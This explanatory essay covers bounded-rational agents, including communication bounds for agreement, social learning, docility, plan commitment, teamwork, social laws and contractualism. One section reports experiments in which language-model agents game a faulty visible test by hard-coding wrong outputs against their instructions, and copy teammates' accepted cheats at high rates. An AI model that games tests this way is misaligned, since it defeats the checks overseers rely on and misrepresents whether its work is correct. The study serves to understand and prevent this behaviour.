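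The guarantee depends on many similar cases with known outcomes, so it doesn't help an agent that meets a stranger or faces a question that will arise only once. Calibrated agents may also fail to share what they know. In the two-coin example, both agents are calibrated when they say 1/2, so they stop there. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) finds that agents who exchange preferred actions may need arbitrarily many bits to agree, even in games that could be solved with little communication. Collina and colleagues' bound applies only to near-agreement on most days.

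### Agents with different priors

Aaronson thinks the common prior is the assumption that fails in real life. Children at Sunday school, for example, are to some extent acquiring a prior over religions, not updating a shared one on what the teacher tells them.

Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, drops this assumption for groups of people and AI systems that have to agree on what the systems should aim for. There are N agents and M objectives, and each objective depends on which of D possible states is the true one. In the final version of the analysis, Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, proves that the agents can agree within ε on every objective, with an overall probability of failure of at most δ, after a number of messages of order:

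MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)

The first term covers the messages needed until the agents' beliefs are compatible with some common prior. It grows with D because, in the worst case, the agents have to keep talking until they have identified the true state. Suppose two agents have one objective that depends on 30 yes-or-no facts. D is then over a billion, while the second term is only about 33,000 for ε = δ = 1/4, ignoring constant factors. (The second term is larger than it needs to be, because Nayebi quotes Aaronson's bound for N agents with δ squared.)

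Nayebi also proves that some problems require at least on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits, whatever method the agents use, and concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable, but this bound alone doesn't show that. For ten agents, 100 objectives and ε = 0.01, it is about 66,000 bits, again ignoring constants, or a few pages of text. The bound would make the task intractable only if the number of objectives were astronomically large. The dependence on D is a more serious obstacle. Nayebi proves a lower bound that also grows with D multiplied by the distance between the agents' priors, for a class of methods in which the agents first construct a common prior and each message changes beliefs only gradually.

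Even for two agents with limited computing power, a common prior, one objective and ε = δ = 1/2, the formula gives about 10^(10^13) steps. Aaronson's analysis gives about 10^11,097 for nearly the same case, so most of the difference comes from applying a looser formula, designed for many agents, to only two. No computer could perform either number of steps.

### Relying on others' estimates

Simpler agents can take a weighted average of what they observe and what others report. *Social Learning in a Changing World* (Frongillo, Schoenebeck and Tamuz, 2017) studies agents that do this to track a changing quantity, such as a price. In each period, an agent measures the quantity imprecisely and sees its neighbours' estimates from the previous period.

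The table applies their model to 100 agents who all see one another's estimates. The figures are invented and assume that the square of the quantity's change in each period averages 1 and the square of the measurement error averages 10.

| How each agent forms its estimate | Average squared error in the long run |
|---|---|
| From its own measurements only | 2.70 |
| With the weights that minimize its own error in each period | 2.11 |
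| With the fixed weights that are best for everyone | 1.87 |
| With the best weights, and one extra remembered number | 0.98 |

Agents that each minimize their own error give their own measurement a weight of 21 percent, but all of them would do better if each used 29 percent. An agent that relies more on the others improves its own estimate but passes on less new information, a loss it doesn't take into account. This has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, although the agents have no conflicting goals about the quantity itself.

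Giving each agent a little more memory helps much more than improving the weights. In the last row, each agent also remembers its best estimate of the quantity's previous value, which it updates when it sees everyone's reports. Frongillo and colleagues prove that when all the agents see one another, no other way of weighting the available information does better. But they assume the agents know how their errors are correlated, which real agents would have to learn.

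### Why it can pay to accept what society teaches

People accept many skills, facts and customs from others without knowing how reliable they are. In *A Mechanism for Social Selection and Successful Altruism* (1990), Simon argued that bounded agents gain by being "docile", meaning ready to learn from others and accept social influence. Society can also teach docile people to act altruistically, to their own disadvantage. Simon compared this disadvantage to a tax on the benefits of docility.

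Let d be what an agent gains from docility and c the cost of the altruism that comes with it. Everyone benefits equally from the altruism of others, whether docile or not, so this benefit cancels out when one compares the two kinds of agent. Docility therefore pays when:

d > c

An agent that could identify and reject the teachings that harm it would gain d without losing c. Simon argues that bounded agents usually can't tell which teachings serve their own interests. As an invented example, suppose an agent learns 20 customs. Following 18 of them gains it 1 each, and following the other two loses it 3 each. Accepting all 20 gains it 12, and rejecting them all gains it nothing. If checking a custom takes effort worth 0.5, checking all 20 and dropping the bad ones gains it only 18 − 10 = 8. Checking them all is better than accepting them all only if each check takes effort worth less than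 0.3.

One objection is that an agent doesn't have to check everything. Customs that require a large sacrifice are often easy to recognize, so an agent could examine only those and accept the rest. If checking the two customs that require a large sacrifice took 1 unit of effort in total, the agent would gain 17. Simon's argument is therefore most convincing for sacrifices that are small, delayed or hard to separate from the benefits.

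The inequality can also hold when the cost c helps no one. Teachers could use docile agents for their own benefit, and those agents would still gain from docility as long as c stayed below d. Simon's argument needs another reason, such as competition between societies, to explain why societies teach altruism instead of obedience to the teachers.

A third difficulty is that d may depend on how many agents are docile. If everyone copies and nobody checks, what they teach one another can become outdated, as can happen when agents give too little weight to their own measurements. Simon's argument is also about evolutionary fitness, so it can guide an agent with other goals only if d and c are measured by those goals.

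### When agents copy a bad shortcut

Agents that learn from one another can also spread bad behaviour. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments that tested this with six commercial language models. The total of 20,111 agents counts each agent once per round played.

Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions were not to tailor code to the tests, and to stop and explain if the agent couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer for that one input.

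Among agents working alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94 percent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, where submissions were not marked as accepted, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of those without one.

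Seeing a cheat doesn't account for all of these differences. The team instructions also said that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, and that sentence alone led 30 of 68 lone agents to cheat. A problem that tempts one member of a team may also tempt the others. A later experiment gives a cleaner comparison, because Vaid chose how many accepted cheats to put in the record:

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
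|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

A single example therefore had a large effect on these models. But Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Luna accounted for about 80 percent of the agents in the experiments, so the overall results reflect that model more than language models in general.

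Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. Agents may treat the acceptance label as permission, since copying fell from 96 to 68 percent when they were also told that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Agents can also see in the record a method that works when every honest solution fails, which could explain why rejection gave only partial protection. When an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated.

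Simon's defence of docility doesn't cover this behaviour. Accepting something unchecked makes sense when checking takes a lot of effort, but these agents had the rule in their own instructions and could compare the cheat with it with almost no effort. The label was also poor evidence that anyone had approved of cheating. In most of the experiments an automatic check assigned it, and the agents could often read that it meant only that the code had passed the visible tests. An agent should trust a label only to the extent that the process that assigned it checks what the agent cares about.

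But the experiments measured only the harm from copying, because the main thing to learn from the record was how to cheat. They don't show that agents should ignore their teammates, and an agent that copies may still do better overall when most of what its teammates have found is useful. The habit of cheating also carried over less in some conditions than in others. On a new problem with an empty record, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 32 percent of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent.

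Warnings from honest teammates worked best when they came before the system accepted a cheat. After a warning, 20 percent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82 percent copied one marked as accepted. Vaid therefore recommends that systems accept work only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before the work is accepted.

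## Can commitments, conventions and norms stand in for thinking?

An agent that accepts its society's customs doesn't have to work out for itself what to do in every situation. It can also save effort by sticking to its own earlier decisions. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) bases a design for a limited agent on this second idea, with plans that both guide what the agent does and reduce how much it has to think about.

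### Plans as filters

Someone who has decided to attend a meeting this afternoon now has to work out how to get there. They can ignore invitations that clash with the meeting and make other plans on the assumption that they will be there. They can leave the route open, because conditions may change before they need to choose one.

The agent in Bratman and colleagues' design filters new options by checking whether they are compatible with its existing plans. It deliberates about the compatible options and drops the rest, unless one triggers an "override", a condition under which the agent reconsiders its plan. The compatibility check has to take much less computation than deliberation, or the filter would save nothing. A simple check might reject any option that overlaps in time with a planned action, although it would sometimes block options the agent could have fitted in.

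Bratman and colleagues call an agent cautious when it reconsiders a plan and bold when it doesn't. Their example is Rosie, a repair robot that plans to fix a computer display by replacing its picture tube.

| What Rosie finds | What Rosie does | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|
| The contrast is off | Reconsiders, and turns up the contrast | Yes |
| The old tube is repairable | Reconsiders, and makes a slightly better repair after a long comparison | No |
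| The old tube is repairable but near the end of its life | Reconsiders, and replaces it as planned | No |
| A spare tube of an inferior kind | Carries on | Yes |
| A slightly better spare, easy to compare | Carries on | No |
| A slightly better spare, but comparing them would delay important work | Carries on | Yes |

No filter can get every case right. An agent that reconsidered only when doing so would lead to a worthwhile change would already know what to change to, so it could switch without reconsidering. A designer can only set the override for kinds of cases. Suppose, with invented figures, that reconsidering takes effort worth 4. If considering alternatives to a new tube saves 20 three times in ten and nothing otherwise, it gains 6 − 4 = 2 on average, even though it usually changes nothing. If a different new tube is better by 2 half the time, considering it loses 3 on average (1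 − 4 = −3). Rosie should therefore reconsider whether to use a new tube, but not which one.

### How often should an agent reconsider?

In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), David Kinny and Michael Georgeff tested bold and cautious agents in a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent scores points by filling holes that appear and disappear. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones wasted time reconsidering plans that were still good. Cautious agents did better when it changed quickly, because they noticed sooner that a hole had gone or a better one had appeared.

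In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the test in a more complicated Tileworld, where agents also needed fuel and earned more for tiles that matched a hole's shape. The experiment covered 14 strengths of commitment and 11 rates of change, with 51 runs of each combination. More committed agents tended to score higher. As the world sped up, the most committed agent's lead over the least committed grew and then shrank. Agents in a slow world had enough time to consider everything, while in a fast one, missed opportunities offset more of the benefit of the time an agent saved by sticking to its plan. The lead was not statistically significant at the slowest and fastest rates.

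Unlike Kinny and Georgeff, Pollack found no rate of change at which commitment lowered the score. This may be because the two experiments defined commitment differently. Even Pollack's most committed agent could reconsider in the middle of a plan, though it seldom did.

### Commitments that others rely on

In Tileworld, an agent that drops a plan affects only its own score. When agents plan together, each bases its own plans on the others' commitments, so dropping a commitment can harm a partner. An agent that considers only its own gains when deciding whether to reopen a plan will do so too often.

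Suppose fireboss A has promised to help fireboss B with a large fire, and then gets a chance to save 6 extra hectares in its own region. If A takes it and B waits for help that never comes, B loses 10 hectares, so the park is 4 hectares worse off than if A had kept its promise. If A warns B immediately, B can make other arrangements and loses only 3 hectares, so the park is 3 hectares better off. Partners therefore need to tell each other when they drop a goal, and dropping one can be right if they give warning.

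The theory of joint intentions makes this duty part of what it means to act as a team. *Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) contrasts ordinary traffic, where drivers coordinate by following signs and rules, with a convoy, where they act together. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) requires team members to be aware of, and care about, how the group effort as a whole is going. A member who comes to believe that the team has achieved its goal, or never will, takes on a new goal: to make this a mutual belief of the team. For example, a convoy driver who hears that the bridge ahead is closed has to tell the others, not just turn off the road.

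Mutual belief is the counterpart of common knowledge, so agents cannot establish it through messages that might get lost, no matter how many they send. A limited agent has to settle for less, such as a single acknowledgement.

Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus's theory of shared plans describes how a group completes a partial plan. The members commit themselves to the activity, to supporting whoever carries out each part, and to certain ways of making the remaining decisions. The group needs no joint intention beyond what its members intend. Hunsberger and Zancanaro point out that the theory doesn't specify these decision procedures, and they propose one for choosing a method and assigning the tasks. Their procedure is itself a shared plan with every detail settled in advance, so the group avoids a regress of deciding how to decide.

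### Do loyal agents earn more?

In *Socially Conscious Decision-Making* (2003), Glass and Grosz simulated a team of 12 agents that maintained a group of computers. Each week the team had 400 tasks, worth between 5 and 100 each. The agents also received 250 to 350 outside offers, which were worth more on average but clashed with tasks they had already accepted. When an agent dropped a task to take an offer, another agent did the task if one was free and able. Otherwise it went undone. All 12 agents shared the cost of the dropped task equally, and the agent that dropped it got less valuable tasks in later weeks.

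Each agent considered its expected income, present and future, and its "brownie points", a private measure of its own reliability:

- points if it keeps the task = current points + value of offer ÷ value of task
- points if it defaults = current points − (value of task)² ÷ value of offer

Suppose an agent with 200 points has a task worth 40 and an offer worth 60. It would have 201.5 points if it kept the task and 173.3, or 14 percent fewer, if it defaulted. If it gives points and income equal weight, it defaults only when it expects to earn less than 86 percent as much by keeping the task as by defaulting. With 1,000 points the threshold rises to 97 percent, so a long record of loyalty makes an agent more willing to default.

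The more weight agents gave to points, the less often they defaulted and the more the team earned from its own tasks. When the team had ten tasks at a time, total income, which includes the outside offers, was highest with a weight of about 0.3 on points. Agents that gave points more weight than this turned down offers that were worth more than the harm from defaulting. With fewer tasks, total income hardly changed over a wide range of weights, and it appeared to be highest when agents gave points no weight.

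Glass and Grosz still advise designers against a weight of zero, because agents with that weight default often and neglect the team's tasks. This advice is hard to justify by the agents' income alone, but it makes sense if the tasks also matter to someone else, such as the people who use the computers.

Knowing when the team would break up made agents less reliable. Agents that knew their team would last 52 weeks began to default noticeably more about ten weeks before the end, and by the last week they defaulted nearly three times as often as agents that didn't know. Glass and Grosz therefore recommend that agents not know how long a commitment will last. They also report related experiments on mixed teams, where less responsible agents earned slightly more than their responsible teammates, who shared the cost of their defaults. But teams of responsible agents did better than teams of irresponsible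 ones.

Brownie points don't save the agents any thinking. The agents still evaluate every offer and have an extra term to calculate, so the experiments test whether loyalty is beneficial, not whether a commitment can replace deliberation.

### Laws for a shared tunnel

In the 1990s, Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz proposed that designers settle some conflicts before the agents meet, through social laws. A social law forbids certain actions in certain situations and otherwise leaves the agents free to choose. In *Co-ordination and Co-operation in Agent Systems*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon discuss the example of two trains that run in opposite directions and share a single-track tunnel, where they crash if both enter at once.

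Suppose both trains are waiting to enter and each cares more about safety than progress. Either would go if it could be sure that the other would stay, but neither can be sure, so both wait indefinitely. If each also cares about the other's safety, it has a further reason to wait. A simple law solves the problem:

1. If both trains are waiting, the eastbound train stays where it is.
2. If one train is in the tunnel, the other stays out.

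The westbound train can now enter without working out what the eastbound train expects it to do. Both trains gain, since the alternative was to wait forever, but the westbound train gains more. The designer could just as easily have favoured the eastbound one. Taking turns would be fairer, but the trains would then have to remember whose turn it was.

The law also fails in cases its designer didn't foresee. If the westbound train breaks down while waiting, the eastbound train has to wait outside an empty tunnel. A solitary agent can override its own plan when something like this happens. But if the eastbound train may enter whenever it judges that the other has broken down, the westbound train can no longer be sure the tunnel is clear. Both trains have to know about any exception and be able to tell when it applies, so a social law is harder to suspend than a private plan.

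Whether agents obey a law depends partly on whose interests it serves. Suppose a pedestrian takes the place of the westbound train, so that a collision would hurt only the pedestrian. A law that lets the train go first requires neither to take a risk, but one that gives the pedestrian priority works only if the train cares about the pedestrian or fears a penalty. Atkinson and Bench-Capon note that a penalty requires someone to detect the offence and enforce the rule. If detection is unreliable, the pedestrian can't count on the train to stop, and the law no longer removes the uncertainty.

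### Laws that no agent gains by breaking

Tennenholtz (1998), in *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria*, asks when self-interested agents would keep to a law without penalties. He assumes that each agent judges an option by the worst result it could bring. A law is stable if it guarantees every agent some chosen minimum payoff, and no agent could guarantee itself more by breaking the law while the others obey. The options the law allows an agent must also be equally good in the worst case.

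A law that leaves agents some choice can be stable even when no law prescribing an exact action is. Suppose two investors each have four options, and the law's designer wants each to earn at least 1. The table gives an investor's own payoffs, which are invented. In this example, at least one investor loses money whenever either chooses C or D.

| Own choice | Other investor chooses A | Other investor chooses B |
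|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | −1 | 4 |
| D | 4 | −1 |

If the designer tells each investor exactly what to choose, each can exploit the other. An investor who knows the other will choose A gets 4 by switching to D, and one who knows the other will choose B gets 4 by switching to C. If the law requires only that each choose A or B, neither investor knows which the other will pick. Breaking the law then risks a loss of 1, while obeying it guarantees a gain of 1.

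This stability depends on agents focusing on the worst case. An investor that maximizes expected utility, and thinks the other is equally likely to choose A or B, expects 1.5 from C and so breaks the law. Tennenholtz considers a worst-case focus reasonable for agents that have promised their users a definite result, such as robots contracted to complete a certain number of tasks.

Finding a stable law can take a lot of computation. If two agents have 20 options each, a designer can easily check all 400 exact instructions, but there are about a trillion ways to restrict both agents' options. Tennenholtz proves that the problem is NP-complete in general, though it becomes manageable when one agent has far fewer options than the other. The designer only has to do this work once, and the agents benefit every time they meet. Some games, however, have no stable law.

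A law can be stable without being good. In the matching game, "choose B" is stable, although both agents would do better if both chose A. If history determines which convention a society has, as Binmore argues, the society can get stuck with the worse one. Agents that follow the convention to avoid thinking are also less likely to notice that A would be better.

### Designing roles around the cost of thinking

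A law can save agents even more computation if it stops them from considering an option at all. Sleight and Durfee (2014), in *Multiagent Metareasoning Through Organizational Design*, describe a program that designs such restrictions automatically. It scores each design by:

performance = expected reward − expected reasoning time ÷ b

The number b sets how reasoning time is weighed against reward. When b is high, reasoning time counts for little. The program estimates the best joint behaviour for a sample of problems, then blocks options one at a time when their reward doesn't justify the reasoning they require.

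Sleight and Durfee tested the designs on two simulated firefighters that move around a grid and put out fires. When the penalty for reasoning was very high, the program let the firefighters consider only fighting a fire where they stood, and as the penalty fell, it let them consider more moves. It often let a firefighter enter a square but not go back, which discouraged the firefighter from rushing to its partner's side of the grid and leaving nearby fires to burn. Over 1,500 test problems, the restricted firefighters never scored higher on average than unrestricted ones, but they needed much less computation. For each penalty level, the best design was roughly the one the program had made for it.

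The restrictions must save at least as much computation as their design takes. If the design takes ten hours and the restrictions save each of two firefighters one second per problem, the savings match the design time after 18,000 problems. This works only if later problems resemble those in the sample. If fires break out in places that a firefighter is not allowed to consider entering, it will ignore them, however much time it has.

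In *Exploring the Effectiveness of Agent Organizations*, Corkill, Garant and Lesser (2015) measured when assigned roles help. In their simulated city, four call centres each directed six fire brigades. In one arrangement, each centre gave priority to fires in its own district. In the other, every centre was responsible for the whole city, and the centres had to settle who would fight each fire.

Districts helped most when there were about 2.2 new fires per time step, close to the most the brigades could handle. With fewer fires, the centres had time to settle their conflicts, and with many more, no arrangement could save the city. Districts also helped much more when conflicts took a long time to settle than when they took none. This fits the idea that roles help by replacing deliberation and negotiation. But the roles have to suit the work. If 60 percent of fires break out in one of four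 districts and the rest are evenly spread, that district's centre has 4.5 times the work of each other centre. Corkill and colleagues found that centres with unsuitable districts spent time on less important fires.

### When to follow a rule and when to negotiate

Designers can't foresee every case, so agents sometimes have to decide whether a rule applies. *Resource-Rational Contractualism* (Levine, Chater, Tenenbaum and Cushman, 2024) treats this as a problem of bounded rationality. Contractualism is a family of moral theories that define the right thing to do as what everyone affected would agree to under suitable conditions. Working out that agreement for every interaction would take far too long, so the paper proposes that people approximate it by following a rule, imagining what the parties would agree to if they bargained, or actually negotiating.

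The best method depends on how much is at stake. Suppose following a rule takes no effort but is wrong in 10 percent of cases, imagining the bargain takes effort worth 1 unit and is wrong in 4 percent, and negotiating takes effort worth 20 units and is never wrong. The table shows the expected total of effort and mistakes for these invented figures.

| Harm from a mistake | Follow the rule | Imagine the bargain | Negotiate |
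|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | **0.5** | 1.2 | 20 |
| 100 | 10 | **5** | 20 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 41 | **20** |

An agent still has to judge the stakes before it chooses a method, and judging them carefully could take as much effort as it hopes to save. It needs a cue it can check quickly, much as Rosie could use the price of a part to decide whether to reopen a plan.

Some evidence comes from experiments on when people think it is acceptable to make or break a rule. In *The Logic of Universalization Guides Moral Judgment* (2020), Levine and colleagues asked about a fisherman who wants to use a powerful new hook that would destroy the fish stock if many people used it. Participants were more likely to object if many others also wanted to use the hook, even when one person's use would do no harm. In *When Rules Are Over-Ruled* (2024), they asked whether someone may damage an absent neighbour's property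 in exchange for money from a stranger. Participants were more willing to allow this when the payment was large and the damage small, as one would expect if they were imagining what the neighbour would accept.

These results suggest that people sometimes look for an agreement that the parties would accept. They are weaker evidence that people choose a method by weighing its accuracy against the effort it takes, the part of the theory that concerns bounded rationality.

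Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) apply the theory to AI systems in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*. They argue that AI systems will have to make decisions that affect people with conflicting values, and that getting everyone's actual agreement would take a lot of time and resources, even for advanced AI. They propose giving the systems a set of methods that trade off accuracy against effort, so that a system could follow a rule in routine cases and reason about what people might agree to in unfamiliar or important ones.

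A simulated agreement can be unfair because the system may misjudge what someone wants, or leave them out, and so reach terms they would have rejected. In the same way, a fireboss that leaves a neighbour out of its sum ignores the neighbour's losses. Actual negotiation lets people speak for themselves, but it tends to favour those who can wait longer. Contractualists try to correct for this by asking what people would agree to under fair conditions, but whoever defines those conditions for an AI system can still favour some people over others.
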